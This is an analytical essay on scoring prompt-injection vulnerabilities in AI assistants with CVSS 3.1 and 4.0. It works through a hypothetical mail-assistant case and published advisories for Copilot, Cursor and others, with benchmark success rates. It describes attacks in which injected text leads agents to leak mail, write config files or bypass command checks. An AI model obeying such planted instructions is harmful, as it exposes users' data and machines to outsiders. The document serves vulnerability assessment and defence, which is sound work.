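If an assistant collects Maria's mail itself, the attack vector is Network. If she instead saves the caterer's document and opens it in an assistant that runs on her laptop, the vector is Local, by analogy with the word processor. But if the injected text makes that assistant send the invoices to the caterer, the attack needs a connection, so the vector is Network again. Under this rule, a prompt injection that steals data will usually be Network, while one that damages files on the laptop may be Local, even if both arrive in the same sort of document.

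The disagreement over how to score malicious documents predates language models. Tripwire, a security company, found that FIRST's own group had given conflicting advice about malicious PDFs under version 3. The user guide recommended Local for malicious content that an attacker could also deliver on a USB drive, while an update to the worked examples recommended Network for a PDF that could arrive over a network or on a USB drive. FIRST has since settled on Local for most documents. NVD analysts follow the same approach, and changed one vendor's Attack Vector value to Local because the vulnerable component parsed a local file.

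Flashpoint, a threat intelligence company, objects that this rule understates the danger, because the attacker behind a malicious file is rarely local. It points out that under version 3, an ordinary flaw that lets someone already on a machine gain more privileges scores 8.4, more than a malicious PDF that runs the attacker's code. The rule does reflect a real difficulty, since the attacker has to get the file onto the victim's machine, but User Interaction already lowers the score for that, so the complaint about the score is fair.

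The two metrics are also linked by definition. The attack vector is Local (AV:L) if the attacker can use the machine himself, at the keyboard or through a remote login, or if he relies on another person to do something for him, such as opening a file. The caterer has no login, and if an analyst decides that ordinary use is not user interaction (UI:N), the caterer fits neither description, because AV:L with UI:N describes an attacker who already has access to the machine.

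### Published vectors for coding assistants

Coding assistants show how vendors handle this in practice, because they read files on a programmer's computer and can run commands there. Wiz, a cloud security company, reports in *CVE-2025-53773* that an attacker could place malicious prompts in source code files, and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for programmers, could then change a project's settings file without asking the user. The attacker could use this to run code on the programmer's machine.

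Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) scores this flaw 7.8, with AV:L/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R, Scope Unchanged and all three impacts High. Microsoft rates user interaction as Required because a user must "trigger the payload in the application". It rates the attack vector as Local because the attack takes place on the machine, and says that "Remote" in the title refers to the attacker's location.

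Six months later Microsoft published an advisory with the same title for another flaw, CVE-2026-21256. *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) has the same CVSS vector except that Attack Vector is Network, which raises the score to 8.8. The stated reason is that an attacker can deliver a malicious prompt remotely without prior access. Immersive (2026), a security training company, describes the attack as a malicious prompt embedded in a codebase, the same delivery method used in 2025.

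The difference of one point comes entirely from the weight for Attack Vector:

- Local: 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.83, plus 5.87 for Impact = 7.71, which rounds up to 7.8
- Network: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84, plus 5.87 for Impact = 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8

The two flaws may differ in ways that Microsoft hasn't disclosed, but Microsoft's stated reason for choosing Network in 2026 would also have applied in 2025. FIRST's browser example favours Local for both flaws if the programmer downloads the project with one program and Copilot then reads it from disk, but Network if Copilot fetches the text itself.

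Microsoft seems to have been unsure about a third flaw, CVE-2026-21516, which affects Copilot in the JetBrains programming tools. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot for Jetbrains Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) lists the attack vector as Network and the score as 8.8, but it also includes an explanation of why the vector is Local. *CVE-2026-21516* (2026), from the vulnerability scanner company Tenable, lists Local and 7.8. Cisco Talos (2026), a threat research group, called the flaw "locally exploitable". A customer could therefore have seen either score in the same week.

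Disagreement about User Interaction can be harder to notice because the score may not change. In July 2026, STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-50510* (2026), a security firm's copy of a Copilot record, had PR:L/UI:N, meaning that the attacker needs an account and no victim has to act. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-58481 · Microsoft · Github Copilot Plugin For Jetbrains Ides* (2026) lists the same flaw with PR:N/UI:R, meaning that the attacker needs no account but a victim has to act. The published description refers to an "unauthorized attacker", which fits PR:N better. Both vectors score 7.8 because version 3.1 gives PR:L the same weight as UI:R, and PR:N the same weight as UI:N. The description concerns the handling of file names, so this may not be a prompt injection, but the arithmetic is the same for any flaw with Scope Unchanged.

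Cursor, a code editor built around an AI agent, had a flaw much like the 2025 Copilot one. According to MITRE's record for CVE-2025-54135, *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), Cursor asked for approval before editing certain sensitive files but not before creating them. One such file configures connections to outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). If the file didn't exist yet, injected text could make the agent create it, and Cursor would then run the attacker's commands. SC Media's *Cursor flaw risks RCE from prompt injections on MCP server, researchers say* describes a demonstration in which the injected text came from a connected service such as Slack.

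The official record for CVE-2025-54135 has the vector AV:N/AC:H/PR:L/UI:N, with Scope Changed and all three impacts High. It lists a score of 8.6, but the formula gives 8.5 for that vector, as does vuln.today's *Cursor CVE-2025-54135* (2025), a page on a vulnerability tracking site. The NVD's own vector, reproduced in cve.yack.one's *CVE-2025-54135*, is the same as the router's and scores 9.8. The two scorers disagree about privileges required, attack complexity and scope, but both chose Network for attack vector and None for user interaction.

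Network is a reasonable value for Attack Vector, because Cursor collected the text from the outside service itself. None is a more doubtful value for User Interaction. According to the record, the attack needed no user approval, but a user may still have interacted in another way. If a programmer had to ask Cursor about her Slack messages before it read them, the analogy with cross-site scripting suggests Required, and the NVD's score would fall to 8.8. If the agent checked Slack by itself, None is right. Microsoft chose Required for Copilot in 2025, although Copilot could also change the file without approval. The differences in Attack Vector and User Interaction account for the whole gap between Copilot's 7.8 and the NVD's 9.8 for Cursor.

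These disputes change the score less in version 4.0 than in earlier versions when an attack takes over a machine completely. The scores below are for an attack that is easy, needs no account, has a High impact on the flawed system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, and causes no harm beyond that system.

| | None | Required in 3.1, Passive in 4.0 | Required in 3.1, Active in 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
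| Version 3.1, Network | 9.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Version 3.1, Local | 8.4 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Version 4.0, Network | 9.3 | 8.7 | 8.6 |
| Version 4.0, Local | 8.6 | 8.5 | 8.4 |

If user interaction is Passive, choosing Network over Local adds only 0.2 points in version 4.0, compared with a full point in version 3.1. The distinction between Passive and Active takes up much of the new definition but changes the score by 0.1. The choice between None and Passive still matters for network attacks, because None puts the flaw in the highest of version 4.0's three levels for ease of access. That choice changes the score by 0.6 points here and by 1.6 for Maria's stolen invoices, more than the equivalent choice does in version 3.1.

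## Attack complexity when an attack works only some of the time

The caterer's instruction can reach Maria's assistant and still fail. The software around a language model usually picks each fragment of text partly at random from the likely ones, so the same email can produce an ordinary summary one time and a leak the next. The command that exploits the router flaw works every time. CVSS has no metric for a success rate, so an analyst who finds that an injection works in 5% of attempts has to express that through the metrics for obstacles to the attack or leave it out.

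### Why a success rate fits neither metric

In version 3.1, the only metric that could reflect this is Attack Complexity, and either of its values is arguable. The caterer can't control what the model does on any one reading, so the attack depends on conditions beyond his control, which supports High. But he can send another email tomorrow with almost no effort. If "repeatable success" means that he will get the invoices sooner or later and can then do it again, the value is Low.

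FIRST split the Attack Complexity metric in version 4.0 because version 3.1 gave the same penalty for defeating a defence such as randomised memory addresses, which takes real engineering, as for repeating an attack until it wins a race condition. Attack Complexity now covers only deliberate defences, and FIRST says it "does not relate to the amount of time or attempts" the attacker needs. Yet the definition of Low still includes the phrase "repeatable success". If Maria's assistant has no special defences and the injection works one time in twenty, the caterer can't count on any particular attempt. Low is probably still right, because he has no defences to evade and FIRST explicitly excludes the number of attempts.

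That leaves Attack Requirements, which is either None or Present. FIRST counts a race condition as Present and notes that the attack "may need to be launched multiple times against a single target". The caterer may also have to repeat his attack, because the model's random choices arise naturally from the way it runs and he doesn't fully control them.

But an engineer can name the condition that a race depends on, and nobody can name one for an injection that works on the seventh try. The flaw is the model's tendency to obey injected instructions, and the 5% success rate measures its strength. The definition of None doesn't settle how to score such an injection, because it requires that the attacker can expect to execute the exploit "under all or most instances of the vulnerability". An email that works one time in twenty against every installed copy of the product meets that definition if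 an instance is a copy, but not if it is an attempt.

Present seems the better of two imperfect values. An injection that works 40% of the time still gets the same value as one that works 0.1% of the time.

The scores below are for the stolen invoices, with a High impact on Confidentiality and no other damage.

| | No obstacle | Obstacle recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Version 3.1, User Interaction None | 7.5 | 5.9 |
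| Version 3.1, User Interaction Required | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| Version 4.0, User Interaction None | 8.7 | 8.2 |
| Version 4.0, User Interaction Passive | 7.1 | 6.0 |

In version 4.0, the score in the last column is the same whether the analyst chooses High for Attack Complexity, Present for Attack Requirements or both, because the lookup table combines the two metrics into two levels. The split makes the vector more informative, but the score still includes the equal penalty that FIRST disliked in version 3.1.

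Researchers who write about attacks on language models often define complexity more broadly than CVSS version 4.0 does. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), it depends on the number of prompts, the number of conversational turns, the execution time and the difficulty of writing the malicious text. Version 4.0 excludes time and attempts. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, suggests that the resources an attack needs may matter more than the attacker's skill, and treats Attack Complexity as the metric that reflects them. That is defensible under version 3.1, which the review uses, but much less so under version 4.0. In its vectors, the review rates complexity High for some attacks and Low for others.

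The success rate is also missing from work that builds on CVSS. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) estimates how easily an attacker could manipulate a clinical assistant. For prompt injection, it uses the CVSS exploitability values of two published flaws, one direct and one indirect. The estimate would be the same whether injections succeeded once in every two attempts or once in every 200.

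### Sixty attempts at 5%

Suppose each of the caterer's emails has a 5% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that all n emails fail is 0.95^n, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^n.

- 10 emails: 1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40
- 14 emails: 1 − 0.95^14 = 0.51
- 60 emails: 1 − 0.95^60 = 0.95

An attacker with sixty tries is therefore almost as likely to succeed as one with a reliable exploit. If the assistant checks for new mail every ten minutes and the caterer sends one email per check, sixty tries take ten hours. If it reads his emails only when Maria asks for a summary, he needs sixty requests from her, and she would probably become suspicious long before then. So User Interaction affects how many attempts he gets, although CVSS scores it separately.

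The 95% figure also assumes that the attempts are independent. An average of 5% could mean that every assistant obeys the email one time in twenty. It could also mean that one assistant in twenty always obeys, perhaps because of how its developer worded the system instructions, and the other nineteen never do. In the second case, sending Maria sixty copies still gives the caterer only a 5% chance.

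Published results tend to fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI models to measure their security. A single strong injection succeeded 4.7% of the time against Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed in 38% of cases after ten tries and in 99% after a hundred. The measured figures were 33.6% and 63%.

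One reason attempts may not be independent is that different wordings can be the same attack. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of successful attacks can consist of repeats. If a model resists the idea they share, the fiftieth rewording adds little to the attacker's chance of success. Dependence can also help the attacker, who may learn from each failure what to change, or help Maria, if her provider blocks a sender after several suspicious emails.

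Success rates also vary between attackers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded in a public competition in November 2026. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded at all, averaging 133 successes each. The company's competitions cover jailbreaks as well as prompt injection, so 2.8% is not a rate for injection alone, but the spread between participants shows that an average is a poor measure of any one attacker. CVSS assumes an attacker who already knows the target well, so the successful quarter of participants is probably the better guide for an analyst.

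### Success rates measured in 2026

The most detailed figures come from system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a model. VentureBeat reports that in the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, no injection succeeded in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, an injection succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt. Within 200 attempts, one succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. An analyst who wanted a single success rate for the model could therefore choose a figure from 0% to 78.6%, depending on the environment, the number of attempts, and the safeguards.

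In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic uses a benchmark that Gray Swan built with government institutes and several developers. It has 28 scenarios in which an injection tries to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, and 1,130 attacks that competition participants wrote. The organisers chose attacks that worked across many models. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may have added safeguards.

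| Model | 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% |

The attacks in this test are fixed, so a model that happens to resist those particular texts looks more robust than it is. Anthropic makes the same point about static benchmarks and adds tests in which the attacker improves through practice. In the coding test, an automated attacker practised on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models before attacking Opus 5. In the computer-use test, it optimised its attacks directly against the 14 test cases. The browser test used attacks by professional testers in 129 environments that the model had not seen in training. The figures below are for Opus 5 without safeguards, in the setting where it reasons before acting. The last column applies the formula for independent attempts to the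 average rate.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 of 129 |

The computer-use result is the most lopsided. The attacker succeeded in 15 of 2,800 attempts, an average of 0.54%. The success rate was 7.5% in one scenario and zero in the other thirteen, so the average does not match the rate in any scenario.

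Safeguards changed these results by very different amounts. In the coding test, Anthropic's probes, which inspect retrieved content for injected instructions before the model acts on it, lowered the rate from 0.56% to 0.18%. In the browser test, the company used both the probes and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and none of the 1,290 attempts succeeded. Attempts within a scenario are not independent, so the 129 scenarios may be the better unit. In that case, zero successes are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with attackers breaking up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios.

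Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests favour the attacker, because real attackers usually can't practise on the target and risk detection with every attempt. That is a fair point about the caterer, who has probably never seen Maria's assistant, but less so about an attacker who can buy a copy of a popular product to practise on. The coding attacker also practised on older models, so one tuned to Opus 5 might do better.

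Results from other tests are hard to combine with these, because even the ranking of one developer's models can depend on the attacks used. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's own figures from August 2026 for three variants of GPT-5.6. Indirect attacks succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The order is reversed on the benchmark in Anthropic's card, where the rates within 15 attempts were 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna.

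OpenAI's figures also show direct attacks succeeding against Sol only about 0.05% of the time. *Securing Educational LLMs* (2025) had rated direct injection low in complexity and indirect injection medium, on its own scale. That rating makes sense for effort, since an indirect attacker must first plant the text somewhere, but the attack that is easier to attempt now seems less likely to succeed.

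Success rates vary even more between products. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that on Gray Swan's tracker in December 2026, 15 attacks were enough to compromise Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. An assistant could easily have the same CVSS 4.0 vector whichever of the two models it ran on.

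### Whether a classifier or training counts as a defence

Most commercial assistants now have some protection against injected instructions, so analysts have to decide whether getting past it makes Attack Complexity High. The protection may be a classifier (a separate program that flags text that looks like an attack) or may come from the model's training.

The argument for High rests on the specification, which assigns that value when an attack depends on evading "security-enhancing techniques in place that would otherwise hinder the attack". An injection classifier exists only for security. It catches attacks only some of the time, but that doesn't disqualify it, because FIRST lists randomised memory addresses as a reason for High even though an attacker can occasionally guess them. On this reading, if Maria's assistant comes with a classifier switched on and the caterer has to get past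 it, the version 4.0 score is 6.0 instead of 7.1.

The case for Low rests on another sentence in the specification, which says that an attack "will always fail" if the attacker takes no action to overcome such defences. About a third as many coding attacks succeeded against Opus 5 with Anthropic's probes on as with them off. If those attacks needed no changes to get past the probes, the caterer could ignore the defence and accept a lower success rate. That would take more attempts, but version 4.0 excludes the number of attempts from Attack Complexity.

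Both readings are sound, and the strength of the defence seems the best way to choose between them. If any classifier were enough to justify High, a vendor could lower its severity scores by adding a poor one. In the browser test, the full set of safeguards cut successful attacks on Opus 4.8 from 31.5% of attempts to 0.08%, a single success. An attack that gets through such a strong defence has very likely had to overcome it, so High is reasonable. For a filter that lets a third of attacks through, Low is closer to the specification's wording. FIRST gives no threshold, so two analysts could still disagree about where High begins.

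Training is a weaker reason to rate Attack Complexity High. It evidently helps, since the attack success rate in the coding test fell from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5. But the analyst is scoring the model's failure to resist, so training that failed can't also count as an obstacle. Similarly, if the router's software checked addresses but missed some dangerous ones, the bad check would be the vulnerability. Counting training would also make Attack Complexity High for almost every injection against a current model, so the metric would no longer distinguish between them. More training doesn't always help, either. Zorz reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack.

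A filter that Maria's employer installs for itself doesn't belong in the Base score under any reading, because FIRST assigns defences specific to one target, such as custom firewall rules, to the Environmental metrics.

### When the model changes and its name does not

FIRST describes Base metrics as "constant over time", and for the router this holds in practice. A given version of its software behaves the same way next year, and a repaired version gets a new version number. FIRST also allows several Base scores for a flaw that affects several versions of a product. But Maria's assistant runs on her vendor's servers, and the vendor can change the model, its instructions or its filters overnight while the product keeps its name.

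Such changes can be large. In an account of its browser agent's defences, Anthropic compares old and improved safeguards around the same models, using an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 10.8% to 1.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 7.6% to 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, a difference no one could have seen from the model name alone.

Changing the model can also make attacks succeed more often. Without safeguards, Claude Sonnet 5 followed 0.93% of the injections in the July browser test and Claude Mythos 5 followed 29.7%, so a vendor that switched from Sonnet to Mythos for other reasons would raise the rate about thirtyfold. Sometimes the model changes from one request to the next. Anthropic's safety classifiers send some Opus 5 requests to Opus 4.8, which was more than twelve times as easy to hijack in the coding test.

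If an analyst rates Attack Complexity Low and Attack Requirements Present, the vector is the same whether the attack succeeds 10.8% or 1.9% of the time, and the invoices are worth as much to the caterer either way. One can defend CVSS by citing this stability, but the score is stable only because it does not account for the success rate. If the analyst instead treats a strong classifier as a reason to rate Attack Complexity High, the vendor can change the correct score by switching the classifier on or off, perhaps without anyone outside the company knowing.

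An analyst can reduce the problem by recording the test date, the exact model, the active defences, and the number of successes and attempts. These details have to go in the written description because the CVSS vector has no field for them, so a program that sorts flaws by score will not use them.

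## Confidentiality and integrity impact when harm depends on what the assistant can reach

Two assistants that obey the caterer's instruction equally often can do very different amounts of harm if one can open Maria's mailbox and the other can only answer her questions. CVSS records harm in its impact metrics. In version 3.1, these contribute up to 5.9 points to the score when Scope is Unchanged, while the four exploitability metrics together contribute up to 3.9.

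### What None, Low and High mean

The definitions below come from FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document*, which uses "impacted component" for whatever suffers the harm.

| Value | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| High | The attacker obtains everything in the component, or obtains only some restricted information but its disclosure "presents a direct, serious impact" | Integrity or protection fails completely, so that the attacker can modify any file, or the attacker can modify only some files but with a direct, serious consequence for the component |
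| Low | The attacker obtains some restricted information without controlling which, or the amount or kind of loss is limited. The component suffers no direct, serious loss | The attacker can modify data without controlling the consequence, or can modify only a limited amount. The component suffers no direct, serious impact |
| None | The component loses no confidentiality | The component loses no integrity |

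Version 4.0 keeps this wording almost unchanged but applies it to systems instead of components.

In both versions, analysts should limit the impact to "a reasonable, final outcome which they are confident an attacker is able to achieve". FIRST gives the example of a web server that reveals its administrator's password to a stranger on the internet. The analyst records only a High impact on Confidentiality, because nobody knows whether the stranger can reach a login page. If someone who already has an account on a machine obtains the same password, all three impacts are High, because he can log in with it. So if the caterer steals an email that contains the password to Maria's bank account, the analyst scores the theft of the email but not any theft from the account.

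Deleting data counts as a loss of Integrity, because FIRST reserves Availability for the operation of the service. An agent that empties Maria's mailbox affects only Integrity if the mail service still works.

### One instruction in three deployments

Suppose a document from the caterer contains an instruction to send last month's invoices to his address, and Maria asks three different products to summarise it.

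- A chatbot without tools tells her at the end of the summary that she should email the invoices to the caterer. The attacker has altered the answer, so Integrity is Low.
- A mail assistant finds the invoices in her mailbox and sends them. Confidentiality is High, because the same trick could fetch any other message.
- An agent that can run commands on her laptop finds the invoices on the disk and uploads them. The instruction asks for nothing more than before, but CVSS scores what the flaw allows. Someone who can make the agent run commands can also change files or disable the laptop, so all three impacts are High.

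The rest of the vector is AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R/S:U in each case, which gives an Exploitability of 2.835.

| Deployment | Impact metrics | Impact + Exploitability | Version 3.1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | C:N/I:L/A:N | 1.412 + 2.835 | 4.3 |
| Mail assistant | C:H/I:N/A:N | 3.595 + 2.835 | 6.5 |
| Agent with command access | C:H/I:H/A:H | 5.873 + 2.835 | 8.8 |

The equivalent scores in version 4.0, with Passive user interaction and all the harm inside the vulnerable system, are 5.3, 7.1 and 8.7.

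According to CIRCL, in October 2026 VulnCheck gave the most severe of these vectors to a flaw in MoviePilot, an open-source program with an AI agent. Attackers could make the agent run commands on its host by hiding instructions in web pages or torrent descriptions. MoviePilot checked for dangerous commands, but attackers could also use the injected text to make the model set an option that bypassed the check.

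Maria's three products could have the same model, document and failure, yet their scores range from near the bottom of Medium to near the top of High. FIRST describes Base metrics as intrinsic and constant across user environments. That can be true of a score for a product with a fixed set of tools, but not of a score for the model itself, because almost all of the impact comes from the tools around it.

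What an assistant can reach often changes without a new version being installed. A user might start with a chatbot, then connect a mailbox, and later give it access to the command line. FIRST tells analysts to assume whatever configuration the attack needs, unless that configuration is unreasonable, for example because it disables security features or contradicts the vendor's documented guidance. A connection that the vendor advertises is clearly reasonable, so a vendor that offers command access should publish the score for command access, 8.8, even if most of its customers only chat. The CVSS SIG's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* likewise describes Base scores as "system-agnostic, worst-case severity" and leaves it to customers to adjust them with Environmental metrics.

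A vendor could instead publish a score for each set of tools. FIRST allows several Base scores for one flaw if each comes with an explanation, and requires the highest if the vendor publishes only one. But the rule mentions only product versions, platforms and operating systems. Guidance from the CVE Program recommends recording deployment dependencies in the CVE record, possibly in a field that describes the scenario for each score. GitLab, Amazon, Microsoft and VulnCheck all entered "GENERAL" in that field in their 2026 records for prompt injection.

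### Web servers and software libraries vary too

Maria's three products give an attacker different powers. Defenders of CVSS can reply that ordinary software also does different amounts of harm in different places. For example, a flaw that exposes every file on a web server gets the same Base score whether the server holds a hobbyist's photographs or a hospital's records. But in that example the attacker has the same power over the server wherever it runs, and only the value of the files varies.

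Software libraries are a closer comparison. A library is code that other developers build into their products, and its author often doesn't know what those products do. FIRST tells analysts to score a flaw in a library for the reasonable worst case and to state their assumptions. In its example of a library that converts images, the analyst assumes that some product passes the library unchecked images from the internet and runs it with high privileges. Each product that uses the library then needs its own score. If a product opens only local files, the attack vector becomes Local, and if it never calls the faulty function, the product's score is 0.

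This approach works fairly well for language models. An analyst who insisted on scoring the model itself would assume an agent with command access and publish 8.8. The chatbot's maker would publish 4.3, and the mail assistant's maker would publish 6.5. A product that never shows the model any text from outsiders would score 0 for this attack. On this view, the three scores are consistent because they belong to three different products.

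Library developers are not entirely satisfied with the guidance. Daniel Stenberg, who created curl, a widely used tool and library for internet transfers, objects in *CVSS is dead to us* that curl runs in countless environments and combinations. Socket, a software security company, quotes him as saying that CVSS is designed for cases "when you know exactly when and how the product is used". Socket also reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gave a curl flaw a score of 9.1 when the curl team considered its severity low. The team has used its own four-level scale for years, according to heise online's *Vulnerability assessment*. The comparison with libraries therefore shows that the problem existed before language models, but it doesn't show that CVSS has solved it.

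An assistant also differs from a software library in two ways that affect scoring. A developer can read a product's code to see whether it calls a library's faulty function, but no one can identify a separate part of the model that follows injected instructions and avoid using it. The company that ships a product containing a library can also score the combination, whereas a user who connects a mailbox to a chatbot creates the combination personally and is unlikely to calculate a CVSS score for it.

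### Whether a misleading answer is a loss of integrity

The chatbot's score of 4.3 depends on treating a misleading answer as a loss of integrity, which is open to dispute. FIRST states in CVSS 4.0 that a system loses integrity when an attacker causes "unauthorized modification of system data". The caterer hasn't modified any stored data, since his document is unchanged and the summary did not exist until the model produced it. Models also write false summaries without an attacker, so Maria had no guarantee of accuracy even before the attack.

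But FIRST also defines integrity more broadly, as the "trustworthiness and veracity of information", and its examples of integrity impacts include web content that an attacker has altered. Someone who reads an altered web page is in much the same position as Maria. An attacker who can choose which mistake a model makes has gained something, even though models also make mistakes without an attacker.

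The caterer could already lie in his own document. The injection also lets him put claims in the assistant's summary and make it leave out a cancellation fee that the document states. A rating of Low seems right for that additional power. Rating every impact None would leave no vulnerability to record, and NIST does not assess such vectors, so the choice is often between a score of 4.3 and no record.

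A High rating is harder to justify. If the caterer's summary persuades Maria to sign a bad contract, she loses money, but High requires a serious consequence for the component, and FIRST does not count users as components. An analyst could more reasonably choose High, which gives a score of 6.5, for the recruiter's system that approves a CV because of a hidden instruction, since the attacker controls the system's only output, the decision.

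Microsoft counts prompt injection as a vulnerability if the unintended output has "a specific security impact", and assesses content problems separately. Its August 2026 record for a prompt injection flaw in the Edge browser for iOS describes the result as spoofing, in which an attacker passes something off as genuine. Microsoft rated both Confidentiality and Integrity Low, for a score of 5.4.

### A leak whose content the model selects

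The caterer may ask the mail assistant for "anything useful" and let the model choose. This seems to fit one phrase in the definition of Low, that the attacker "does not have control over what information is obtained". Rating Confidentiality Low would reduce the mail assistant's score from 6.5 to 4.3.

That reading relies too heavily on one phrase. Low also requires that the disclosure cause no direct, serious loss, and a single email containing a password could cause one even if the attacker didn't choose it. The caterer also has more control than the phrase suggests, because he can ask specifically for invoices and try again if the first attempt produces only newsletters. For Availability, FIRST counts a flaw as High if repeated attacks eventually stop a service, even though each attack does little. It offers no such example for Confidentiality, but the same reasoning would apply to an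 attacker who extracts a mailbox's contents one message at a time.

The data the assistant can search is probably a better guide to confidentiality impact than the content of one leak. If the assistant can search Maria's whole mailbox, the reasonable worst case is High. If it can access only the current conversation, Low is more likely to be right. But analysts must also be confident that the attacker can achieve the outcome, and a researcher who has obtained ten newsletters hasn't shown that an attacker can get invoices. Analysts can test this by planting a secret in a test mailbox and trying to retrieve it with an injection.

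In version 4.0, integrity also suffers if a user can deny critical actions and the system cannot tell who took them. FIRST applies this to attackers who impersonate another user with the same privileges. When the assistant sends the invoices from Maria's address, its logs may not show whether she or the caterer's text caused it. An analyst could then add a Low impact on Integrity, though the score would stay at 7.1. In October 2026, GitLab reported a similar problem where one user's text could make an AI agent run commands that appeared to come from other users.

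### How far the damage extends

The mail assistant's score also depends on whether the mailbox counts as part of the flawed system, which version 3.1 covers under Scope. Everything under one security authority belongs to the same scope, and so does any component that serves only the flawed one, even if it has its own authority. If the harm reaches another scope, the impact metrics describe whichever component is harmed more.

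CVSS 4.0 rates harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to subsequent systems. As in version 3.1, anything that serves only one product counts as part of that product.

FIRST's examples suggest different answers to whether an assistant's mailbox is part of the flawed system. Some suggest that it is. In the SQL injection example, the website and its database usually share credentials, so they belong to the same system. In another, an application gives its users restricted access to shared resources, and an attacker uses a flaw to reach more of them. Scope does not change, because a valid path across the trust boundary already existed. Maria's assistant also has a valid path, because she has given it permission to read her mail.

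In cross-site scripting, by contrast, the flaw is in a website, but the script runs in a visitor's browser, which FIRST treats as a subsequent system. Maintainers of ordinary software also find this distinction difficult. A contributor to *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, a discussion on the forum of the wiki platform XWiki, asks how one of FIRST's examples can list no direct impact on a website's confidentiality when the attacker can read content and act as the victim. The same doubt applies to an injected assistant, which also acts as the victim.

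Here is the leak from Maria's mailbox with the boundary in three places, counting only the lost mail.

| What counts as the flawed system | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The model | S:C/C:H, 7.4 | VC:N/SC:H, 6.3 |
| The application, with the mailbox outside it | S:C/C:H, 7.4 | VC:N/SC:H, 6.3 |
| Everything Maria's account can open | S:U/C:H, 6.5 | VC:H/SC:N, 7.1 |

The model is the least plausible system boundary. It enforces no access control, so it isn't a security authority, and Maria uses an assistant rather than a bare model. The application fits the definition of a system better. Maria also reads her mail on her phone, so the mailbox doesn't exist solely for the assistant, and that is one reason to leave the mailbox outside the system. But if the assistant keeps its own searchable copy of her mail and the leak comes from that copy, the loss is inside the application and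 the version 4.0 score rises to 7.1. The vector would then depend on how the developer stores the mail.

The harm is best described in terms of Maria's user account, because the attacker can reach whatever her permissions allow. But an account isn't a body of computing logic, so it doesn't meet FIRST's definition of a system. The examples about shared credentials and valid paths still lead to the same vector and seem closer to this case than cross-site scripting does, so Scope is Unchanged in the three-deployment example. Other scorers may well decide differently, as they did for EchoLeak.

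In the table, counting the mailbox as outside the flawed system raises the version 3.1 score by 0.9 points but lowers the version 4.0 score by 0.8. Version 3.1's formula raises the score when Scope is Changed, while version 4.0 assigns a flaw that leaves its own system unharmed to the lowest level for damage to that system.

This has already produced contradictory scores for a real flaw. Context7 supplies documentation to coding agents, and attackers could put malicious instructions in that documentation. An agent that requested it could then send the attackers passwords from the programmer's machine or delete files there. VulnCheck placed all the harm outside Context7, which is reasonable because the programmer's machine is clearly a different system. The flaw scored 9.0 (Critical) under CVSS 3.1 and 6.4 (Medium) under CVSS 4.0.

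The severity rating for a flaw in nnU-Net, an image-segmentation project on GitHub, depends on the choice of Scope. The project used an AI agent to sort incoming problem reports, and anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report containing instructions. The agent had permission to comment on the report and change its labels. In the published record, Scope is Changed and Confidentiality and Integrity are both Low, which gives a score of 7.2. If the injected text could only misuse permissions the agent already had, FIRST's example of a valid path supports rating Scope as Unchanged. That would lower the score to 6.5 and the rating from High to Medium.

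For the agent on Maria's laptop, the closest example is a PDF reader that lets an attacker damage other files on the same computer. Scope is Unchanged because the reader has no access controls separate from the operating system's. If the agent runs in a sandbox and the attack escapes it, the analyst should choose Changed, and the score rises from 8.8 to 9.6. A product whose sandbox fails can therefore score higher than one that never had a sandbox. FIRST explains that the flaw then usually lies in whatever enforces the boundary. The sandbox would probably need its own record, and the analyst could publish an additional score for the two flaws used together.

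### Instructions that persist or spread

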